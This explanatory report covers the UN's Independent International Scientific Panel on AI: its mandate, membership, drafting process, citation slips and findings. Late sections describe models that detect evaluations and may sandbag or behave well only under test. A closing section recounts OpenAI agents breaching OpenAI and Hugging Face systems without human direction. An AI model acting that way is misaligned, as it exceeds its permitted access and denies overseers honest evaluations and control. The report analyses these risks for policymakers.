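# The annual report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

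## What is the report, who asked for it and where does it go?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who report to the United Nations every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly set it up in August 2025. Its members synthesise existing research but do not tell governments which policies to adopt.

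As of early December 2026, the Panel has published a preliminary annual report, dated 1 July 2026, and two thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on a single subject, but no full annual report. The first brief came out on 21 September with a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief is about an incident in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal using tools, with little human oversight.) The second brief, on how countries can build their own AI capacity, followed in late November, just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The next annual report is due in time for a UN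 meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel promised an "inaugural annual report" for July 2026. By 15 June a media advisory from the United Nations (2026) was calling the document preliminary, though the meeting programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* still listed a presentation of the "annual report". In its launch release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the document as initial work ahead of a "first comprehensive report in 2027", so citing it as the UN's annual assessment of AI overstates the status the Panel gave it. The short schedule probably explains the change, since the members first met on 3 March and published less than four months later, on 1 July.

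### From an advisory body to a resolution

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a dialogue open to all countries in 2024. That September, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future. It committed them to creating both the panel and the dialogue. Negotiating the terms of reference in New York took several more months, with Spain and Costa Rica leading the talks, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

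The General Assembly adopted the resulting AI resolution, A/RES/79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States let it pass without a vote, which looks odd in hindsight. According to the UN press release *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a recorded vote that same morning on a different text, about cooperation with a group of post-Soviet states, and was the only country to vote against it. Its formal "no" on the AI panel came six months later, when the Assembly voted on the 40 proposed members.

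Other governments used the August meeting to state their priorities. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (the main bloc of developing countries) and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core demand for help with building AI capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. China raised capacity-building again in February 2026 and asked the Panel to treat it as a core issue. The Panel chose that subject for its second brief, but it is not known whether the lobbying influenced the choice.

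The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires the Panel to produce one summary report a year, "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum that the resolution also created. The Panel can also publish thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". These are optional but important, because a yearly report is slow for this field and the briefs let the Panel respond to events between reports. The Panel had published a paper on the summer 2026 Hugging Face breach by September.

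The Panel also updates the General Assembly up to twice a year, at sessions where governments can respond directly to the co-chairs. A transcript from the United Nations (2026) records one such briefing on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the preliminary report came out. Members may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution came with no new budget, so the Secretary-General has to find staff support "within existing resources". The Assembly also encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public.

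The Panel and the Dialogue may deal only with the non-military domain. In June 2025, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned that domain only in describing what the Compact covers. By 17 July, in the fourth revision, negotiators had confined the activities of both bodies to the non-military domain and added that these "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The final text keeps that language.

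### What "non-prescriptive" rules out

The resolution calls for a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the Panel gives evidence that bears on a policy choice and stops short of recommending one. Two invented sentences show the difference:

- "In tests of five chatbots, safety filters failed three times as often in Amharic as in English."
- "Governments should keep chatbots out of public services until their filters work equally well in every official language."

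The Panel may write the first sentence. A health minister who reads it might ban the chatbots, pay for better test data in Amharic, or decide that patients are better off with a flawed chatbot than with none. The mandate excludes the second sentence because the Panel would be making that decision for the minister.

In practice, the line between informing and recommending is blurrier. The Panel argued in its second brief, in Xinhua's paraphrase, that the choice of technology "should follow from" the problem, the resources and national priorities. That is a recommendation, although it leaves the choice to each country. The rule also covers only what the Panel writes, so other people can add a call to action to its findings. Guterres did this in the launch release for the preliminary report, urging all leaders to act "together, and without delay".

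Some of the Panel's audience would like it to do more than its mandate allows. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, written for the South Centre, a policy organisation in Geneva, Danish (2026) represented developing countries' interests. Most of the requests fit the mandate, such as a map of the overlapping forums that discuss AI rules, or an estimate of the value that AI companies extract from poorer countries' data. But Danish also wanted the Panel to "advocate for allocating resources" so that developing countries can take part in those forums. The Panel could document the shortage of resources but could not ask for the money.

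### Forty names and one vote

The UN ran an open call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which also coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Guterres then sent the General Assembly a list of 40 candidates.

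The resolution required candidates to have outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and the list as a whole to balance regions, genders and levels of technological development. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. Members serve in a personal capacity, but member states could nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General had to give those nominations "due consideration". The final list had 21 men and 19 women, from all five of the UN's regional groups.

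The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had asked for the recorded vote and considered the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

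Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but abstained because of "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, who the representative alleged had a role in managing a large state-owned bank. The Assembly was voting on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not vote against one name alone. The members' terms run from the day of the vote to 11 February 2029.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The resolution requires one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize. The full group first met in person in Madrid in April, according to the panel's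 home page. The report was published about two months later.

### The Global Dialogue and the Geneva presentation

The report officially goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an already scheduled UN conference. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attend to compare national approaches and discuss cooperation on subjects ranging from safety and human rights to open-source models. According to the United Nations FAQ, the Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce anything. Its participants do not negotiate a declaration. Two ambassadors chair each session and write a summary of it in their own names.

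The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum where all 193 member states sat at the same table. CADE counted delegations from only 163 countries, so Brookings seems to be describing who was invited rather than who attended.

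The Panel had an hour on the first morning, before the ministers' speeches. According to the programme in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Bengio and Ressa were to give opening presentations, and other Panel members, governments and other participants were then to respond with brief reflections. Delegates had received the report five days before the session. eTrade for all reported that discussion of the findings continued under four parallel themes, including the protection of human rights and the gap in AI capacity between countries.

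The co-chairs' summary of the meeting did not appear until September. A digest of it, the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, and closing them takes sustained investment.
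- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

None of these four points repeats the central warning of the Panel's preliminary report, that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Guterres came closer in Geneva, where he drew lessons from the report about the speed of AI development, the concentration of power over it and the persuasiveness of AI-enabled falsehoods. Governments were already saying most of what they converged on in 2025, before the Panel had any members, so the report probably deserves little credit for it. The co-chairs also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's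 *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

### The timetable for 2027

The second Dialogue is still planned for New York, as the resolution set out, and is now scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2027*, it will run back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development, as the resolution also provided. The United Nations' official page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, announces that the new co-chairs, appointed on 16 October 2026, are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea.

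Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors because, besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will go into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. That review belongs to the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and the Center on International Cooperation gives September as its date. The United Nations FAQ therefore cannot be right in describing the New York session as "coinciding" with the review.

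At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms of reference. By then, governments will have had the first full annual report for about four months, and the Panel's members will have about seventeen months left in their terms.

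## How is the report written, and how far does it follow the IPCC?

The obvious model for a UN science panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess climate research. Like the IPCC, the AI Panel summarises published studies and does no research of its own, but the two differ in who controls the text. Governments take part in nearly every stage of an IPCC report, and outside experts comment on its drafts. The AI Panel's 40 members wrote their preliminary report by themselves in about three months.

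### Three months of drafting

The members first met on 3 March 2026, and few of them knew each other. At the co-chairs' briefing to the General Assembly on 19 June, Bengio explained how they had organised the work (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The whole Panel picked seven themes, ranging from the science of AI to child safety, and formed a working group for each. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule and circulated drafts, but had no extra say over the content. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and sit in on their meetings, and all 40 met online each week.

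The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held their only in-person plenary in Madrid, over three days in April. There they created an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to settle urgent editing questions. Most members had two or three meetings a week, and in its preliminary report the panel counts over 60 virtual meetings in all. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. The finished document has 386 references, including some duplicates, perhaps because seven groups each supplied their own.

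The report's disclaimer describes "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This rule probably helped the 40 members finish on time, but readers cannot tell which findings all of them support and which some doubted.

A claim can stay in the report even if several members think it too strong, so parts of the text may go well beyond the concerns that all members share. Ressa told the Assembly that consensus pulls a text towards the centre, so delegates would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That would be true if every member had to endorse every claim.

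At the same briefing, the European Union's delegate asked how the Panel settles genuine scientific disagreements and how the report would show them. The published report covers disputes in the research literature, such as the very wide spread of economic forecasts, but does not record any between Panel members.

### How the IPCC does it

The IPCC's procedures divide the work into four steps:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. The member governments then amend and approve that outline, so they have the last word on which questions the report will cover.
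2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among the nominees.
3. The authors write a first draft and outside experts comment on it. Experts and governments both comment on the second draft. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every substantive comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies.
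4. Governments comment on the final draft of the summary for policymakers, the short version that most officials read, and then meet to approve it line by line. The authors attend, to make sure that no change contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept the full report without going through its wording.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compared the panel with the IPCC in June 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke argues that a science panel needs governments to be involved enough to care about its findings, but not so involved that they distort them. The IPCC manages this by giving scientists and governments separate tasks, but a full cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

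IPCC authors must also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding on a five-level scale, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use words with set meanings. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Readers can therefore compare claims from chapters written by different people.

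The Panel's preliminary report has no confidence scale. It uses ordinary hedges such as "may", "reportedly" and "evidence is growing", but does not define how strong the evidence must be for each. A section near the end lists seven areas where the Panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the effect of AI on jobs and the risk that AI helps someone create a pandemic. The list is useful, but it covers whole subjects, so it does not help a reader weigh individual claims.

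The evidence on jobs shows what a confidence scale would add. The Panel cites a US study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, and Danish data showing almost no effect. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the results could also differ because the studies covered different people or measured different things. An IPCC author would have to attach a confidence level to the Panel's explanation, and it would probably be low with only one study from each country.

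| | The Panel's preliminary report | IPCC assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of cycle | About three months for this report; a year from now on | Six to seven years |
| Who sets the questions | The Panel's members, within the UN resolution | Experts draft an outline and governments approve it |
| Outside review | The report mentions none | Experts review the first draft; experts and governments review the second |
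| Who approves the text | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Governments, line by line for the summary |
| How it expresses uncertainty | Ordinary hedges and a list of evidence gaps | Fixed scales for confidence and likelihood |

### Why the Panel works differently

Governments deliberately kept themselves out of the Panel's drafting, though they could have chosen a design closer to the IPCC's. A proposal from Oxford, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), included an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could guide the Panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The final resolution does not include a council of member states.

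Leaving governments out also saves a lot of time. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a report on a six-year cycle would describe systems that nobody uses any more. As an example of rapid progress, the preliminary report cites CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

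Governments have some informal say over the questions. At the June briefing, the EU's delegate suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including the environment and the impact of AI on children. Twelve days later, the preliminary report listed both of these as possible briefs, though the Panel may well have chosen them already. On the same page, the Panel offers to "take on new tasks as set by Member States". If governments regularly accepted that offer, the process would start to look like IPCC scoping.

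None of this explains the lack of outside expert review. The Panel could send its drafts to scientists with no connection to a government and keep its independence. The report describes wider consultation with external experts as something for later, and Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up a mechanism for it. Lack of time is the most likely reason the Panel skipped outside review the first time.

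A gap in the resolution may have contributed. Oweke explained for the Council on Foreign Relations that the resolution does not set out how the Panel should define its rules of procedure and working methods. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules for conflicts of interest, report preparation and approval. The Panel has no equivalent, and its members had to work out their own procedures while already drafting.

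Public documents give little sign that the Panel has since adopted formal rules or a review process. The United Nations FAQ, which predates the July report, mentions disclosure of interests and informal consultation with outside experts. It also says that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the Panel repeated this in its September press release. Neither document mentions rules of procedure or review by outside scientists. The exemption from UN review protects the Panel from interference, but it also removes one possible check on the text, and the Panel has not announced a replacement.

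Oweke also warned that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The first brief, which describes a serious security incident, fits that description. The Panel released it as an "advance unedited version", timed for the week when world leaders gathered in New York. The difference in scrutiny may be smaller than Oweke expected, though, since the preliminary report does not seem to have had outside reviewers either.

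The official publicity suggested more checking than the report describes. In the UN's launch release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said "those realities" were now on the record and "independently verified". The Panel wrote the report independently of governments, but its work was to summarise published studies, and the process it describes includes no stage for verifying them.

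### Following claims back to their sources

The executive summary has no references, so to check a claim a reader must find the matching passage in the body and look up the source cited there. Several claims changed between the source and the summary.

In self-driving chemistry labs, AI software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. According to the summary, these labs have raised the "speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold. Two passages in the body make the weaker claim that the labs' data throughput, the rate at which they collect measurements, rose more than tenfold. Both rely on the same 2025 paper, whose title describes "flow-driven data intensification".

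Collecting data is only one part of discovering a material. Suppose a project takes 50 working days, with 10 spent on measurements and 40 on planning, making and testing the candidates. If the lab collects the same amount of data ten times as fast, the measurements take one day and the whole project takes 41, so discovery is about 1.2 times as fast. The gain would be close to tenfold only if measurement took up nearly all the time. This difference matters to a government deciding whether to pay for such a lab.

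The summary also misstates a figure about jobs. It says that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", while the chapter on the economy says that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The chapter has the right year, since the title of the cited paper ends in "1940–2018". Leaving out the country matters more than the five-year error, because the figure then seems to apply to the whole world. The same chapter warns that evidence from rich countries may not hold in the countries where two thirds of the world's workers live.

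The summary also says that over a billion people use conversational AI each week. That is probably true, but the body never gives the figure. A footnote in the body reports that ChatGPT alone is approaching a billion weekly users and that other providers have hundreds of millions, and adds that no provider publishes a comparable total. The summary also says that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has made more than 200 million predictions and has been used by over 3 million researchers. The body does not mention AlphaFold, so the report gives no source for that claim.

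Some of the references in the body are wrong. A sentence about gains from well-designed AI teaching tools, used by well-prepared teachers, cites only a 2017 paper on the One Laptop per Child programme. That paper reports a trial of ordinary laptops in rural Peruvian primary schools that found no effect on maths or language test scores. The claim may be sound, but a 2025 randomised trial cited in another chapter, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, would have been a much better source.

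A sentence on how synthetic media make it harder to recognise genuine content has a similar fault, as it cites only a paper on how much code-writing models memorise. Nearly the same sentence appears again in the chapter on security, but there it cites the previous paper in the reference list, which is about harmful uses of generative AI, so the first citation is probably a typing error, 120 instead of 119.

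The body of the report applies one company's figure to AI developers in general. The section on AI agents states that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, citing a blog post about Google by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Other developers may have similar numbers, but the post cannot establish that.

These mistakes do not undermine the Panel's main warning about safeguards, which rests on other evidence. Outside reviewers are good at finding mistakes like these. An economist would probably have noticed the missing country in the jobs figure, and a chemist would probably have noticed the jump from data to discovery. Any reviewer could have found the mistake about the laptop paper by reading the paper's title in the reference list.

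Review does not prevent every error. The IPCC's 2007 assessment included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the IPCC admitted in 2010 was wrong. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly.

### A yearly report that does use outside reviewers

The Panel could publish every year and still have outsiders read its drafts. The International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, does both. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, also chairs that report.

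A team of researchers under Bengio writes the Safety Report, with contributions from about 100 experts. An advisory panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and by bodies such as the EU and the OECD, comments on the drafts, as do reviewers from companies and civil society. Governments therefore see the text before publication, but they do not approve it line by line, and the writers decide what goes in. This puts the Safety Report somewhere between the IPCC and the UN Panel.

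The Safety Report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. The Panel's remit also includes the benefits of AI and systems that do a single task, such as screening for eye disease or forecasting crop failures. The Panel's members come from a wider range of countries than the Safety Report's writing team, and the General Assembly appointed them, which gives the Panel a political standing that the Safety Report lacks.

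The Panel's preliminary report and the Safety Report overlap enough that they are not independent sources, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. The Panel cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report at least seven times. One of those citations supports the "evidence dilemma", the idea that by the time evidence of a harm is clear, it may be too late to act on it. That idea is central to the Panel's case for acting early.

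The Panel has about ten months between its preliminary report and the New York meeting in May 2027, roughly three times as long as it had for that report. That is enough time for at least one round of outside review if the members finish a draft by early spring.

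## What did the first report and the briefs find?

The preliminary report is about 60 pages long, including the references. After an introduction on why governments need an assessment now, it sets out eight findings that cut across subjects:

- AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them.
- Only a handful of companies and countries have trained frontier models, the most capable systems of their time.
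- Both the inputs to AI and its effects are uneven across regions and languages.
- Access to AI is not enough, because countries also need the capacity to influence how it develops.
- AI is useful only where skills, institutions and infrastructure support it.
- AI agents need a different kind of oversight from chatbots.
- AI can erode people's shared sense of what is real.
- AI is changing human rights, including children's rights.

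Seven chapters follow, one for each working group's domain: AI science, applications such as health and education, the economy, security and the environment, democracy and human rights, culture and child safety, and governance. The report ends with a short list of evidence gaps. The eight findings and the chapters cite many of the same studies, so a figure that appears in both usually comes from a single source.

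### The evidence dilemma

The Panel's central argument is that governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act on it. Most of the reasons the Panel gives for this delay concern testing.

AI developers largely test their own systems. They design most of the safety tests and choose which results officials see, apart from some legally required disclosures. Unlike makers of drugs and aircraft, they do not face standard assessments by outsiders.

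Public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, also become less useful over time. A model may have memorised the answers from its training data, or the test may become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026. A model that scores 95% and one that scores 97% differ by about four answers, which could be due to chance.

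The Panel also cites Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can often detect when researchers are evaluating them. A model that detects a test could behave well only during the test, or hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly.

These problems make a strong case for better testing but a weaker one for regulating before the evidence is in, because a premature rule can also do damage. Whether to wait depends largely on which mistake is easier to undo. A school system can cancel a contract for a bad chatbot within a year, but nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) once people have copied it. The Panel notes that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible", but it does not sort the risks by how reversible they are, which would help a government decide where to act first.

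The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests testing models on tasks in realistic settings, examining what happens inside them, and monitoring them after release. Each has a practical obstacle. For instance, realistic tests cost more than quizzes, and outside examiners cannot look inside a closed model unless its developer lets them.

### Who builds AI, and in which languages it works

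In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. The Panel took these figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues, who estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The shares therefore apply only to known clusters, but they are sometimes repeated as shares of the world total. One of the report's captions has the United States hosting close to 75% of *global* capacity. At the launch, according to a United Nations transcript, a journalist put the two countries' combined share at roughly 90% of all AI computing power. The American lead is real, but its exact size is less certain than these two statements suggest.

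Companies made 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Of all the notable models, 59 came from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. The compilers judge which models are notable, so a different list would give different totals. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with single companies holding at least 80% of the world market at several steps. ASML dominates the market for machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC dominates the manufacturing of those chips, and NVIDIA dominates their design. A country that wants its own frontier model has to buy from all three or find a substitute.

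Language is another source of inequality. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test models for only a small fraction of them. Occhini and colleagues (2026) estimate that over 1,000 languages have the social, digital and data foundations AI systems need to include them. The Panel says these languages remain unserved, which suggests underinvestment is a large part of the problem.

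Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English.

### What the benefits depend on

The Panel finds the best evidence of benefits for AI systems that are built for one task and used in an institution that already works. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening prevented blindness because an existing care network could treat the people identified.

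Some of the other health evidence is weaker. The Panel reports that an AI assistant in a national health app reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a "comparable foreign solution", but does not name the product. Its source, a trade magazine article about an assistant from the health business of Sber, a Russian bank, is weak support for a comparison with a competitor.

The most informative example is a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. One group practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, another used a tutoring version that gave hints and led them through the steps, and a control group had no AI. When practising, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher.

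The students then took a test without AI. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never used it, probably because they had let it do the work. The tutor largely prevented this harm, but its users did only about as well as the control group, so the practice scores had made both products look more useful for learning than they were. The Panel presents the trial under a heading about "durable learning", which is a little generous, since the experiment showed how to avoid a loss but found no lasting gain.

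### Persuasion, children and control

On persuasion, the Panel relies mainly on Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who tested how far chatbots could change people's political opinions. Extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 51% gain would turn a 6-point shift in opinion on a 100-point scale into a shift of about 9 points. The Panel also reports that false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

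The report cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also warns about adults and children relying on chatbots for companionship or therapy. It says at least 24% of American adults use chatbots this way, and that the practice has spread much faster than the evidence on its safety has grown.

The Panel's main finding about AI agents is that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. There is also no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. In July the clearest examples of agents breaking safety instructions came from laboratory tests.

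### Two studies of jobs

The Panel infers that American and Danish studies of jobs produced conflicting results because the two countries have different institutions. Whether that explanation is right depends on what each study measured.

The American figure, a relative fall in employment of about 15% among workers aged 22 to 25, comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from a large payroll company to compare employment among young people in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as software development, with employment among those in less exposed jobs. The 15% is the gap that opened between the two groups, so the number of young people in exposed jobs did not necessarily fall by that much.

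Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied how chatbots affected the people and workplaces in Denmark that adopted them. They surveyed about 25,000 workers of all ages in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who had taken up chatbots, or whose employers encouraged it, with workers in the same occupations who had not.

The two methods could give different answers in the same country. If every Danish software firm had stopped hiring graduates in 2023, whether or not it encouraged chatbot use, young people's employment in software would have dropped sharply, as it did in the American data. But a comparison between firms that encouraged chatbot use and firms that did not would have shown no effect, because both groups had changed by the same amount.

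The Panel's inference about institutions therefore does not follow from these studies. It could still be true, since Danish and American labour markets differ in many ways. To test it, researchers would have to apply one method to both countries and rule out other causes, such as a local slump in technology hiring. The Panel is more careful in its list of evidence gaps, where it says that research "does not allow a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects", which is a better summary of the two studies.

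### What the Panel cannot yet conclude

The list has seven entries:

- **Productivity:** whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy.
- **Jobs:** how AI will change employment, and whether the new work will be good and widely available.
- **Chemical and biological misuse:** how much AI raises the risk from people outside governments, and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.
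- **Environment:** the full cost in energy, water, emissions, minerals and waste, which nobody yet measures in a standard way.
- **Supply chain:** the combined effects of AI production, from mining to the disposal of old hardware.
- **Governance:** whether existing laws, standards and voluntary commitments work in practice.
- **People and societies:** how millions of individual conversations with AI affect culture, autonomy and democracy over time.

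The entry on governance is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, where the Panel says that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. If there is little evidence that the instruments work, it is too early to say that governments already have most of what they need.

The entry on productivity reflects widely varying forecasts. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% over a decade to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital). In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

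The Panel tries to anchor this range with a survey by Karger and colleagues (2026), in which the median forecast for the United States is about 1.2% a year by 2030. The main text calls this figure AI's contribution to productivity, but a footnote describes it as productivity growth from all causes. American productivity of this kind has grown roughly 1% a year for decades. If the footnote is right, the forecasters expected AI to add very little, whereas the main text implies AI would roughly double the usual rate.

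### How fast the figures aged

Ressa told journalists at the launch that the Panel's numbers ran through May, which "already feels like a while ago". Her main example was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. The top score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (2026) reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

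The two scores are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's model had tools, which on tests like this usually means web search and code execution. The Panel took its figure from a public leaderboard and does not say whether the models on it had tools. Some of the 29-point gain may come from the tools, but 45% clearly understates what AI can now do on this test.

The report's measure of progress in software has aged too. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Panel reported that this length was doubling every four to seven months. Its chart gives 6.6 months for the longer trend and 4.6 months for the period since October 2024. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6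 months. Small changes in a doubling time make a big difference over a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year |
| --- | --- |
| 6.6 months | about 3.5 times |
| 4.6 months | about 6 times |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The Panel wrote that if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By November, METR reported that the best public models could complete tasks with checkable answers that take people 27 hours, or more than three working days. METR's recent measurements use new and harder tasks, so part of the increase could come from the change in the test.

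Other findings will stay accurate longer. It takes years to build chip factories or collect good data in a neglected language, so the figures on concentration and language should still be roughly right in May 2027. The Turkish experiment used GPT-4, a 2023 model, but its lesson about students letting a chatbot do their homework probably applies at least as much to stronger models.

### The September brief

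The Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers an incident that happened between May and July 2026, too late for the Panel to analyse in the preliminary report. OpenAI's agents breached parts of the company's own systems and Hugging Face's, and no human directed the individual steps. The brief relied on what the two companies had disclosed, METR's independent inquiry and other research into AI agents.

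The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. In the Panel's press release, Bengio named three conditions that could lead to this: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident, which gave the Panel a case involving real companies' systems to consider alongside the laboratory evidence in its July report.

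The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It argues that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. That is correct, but one incident is also weak evidence of how often such failures occur. The Panel adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar problems, but does not recommend any of their methods.

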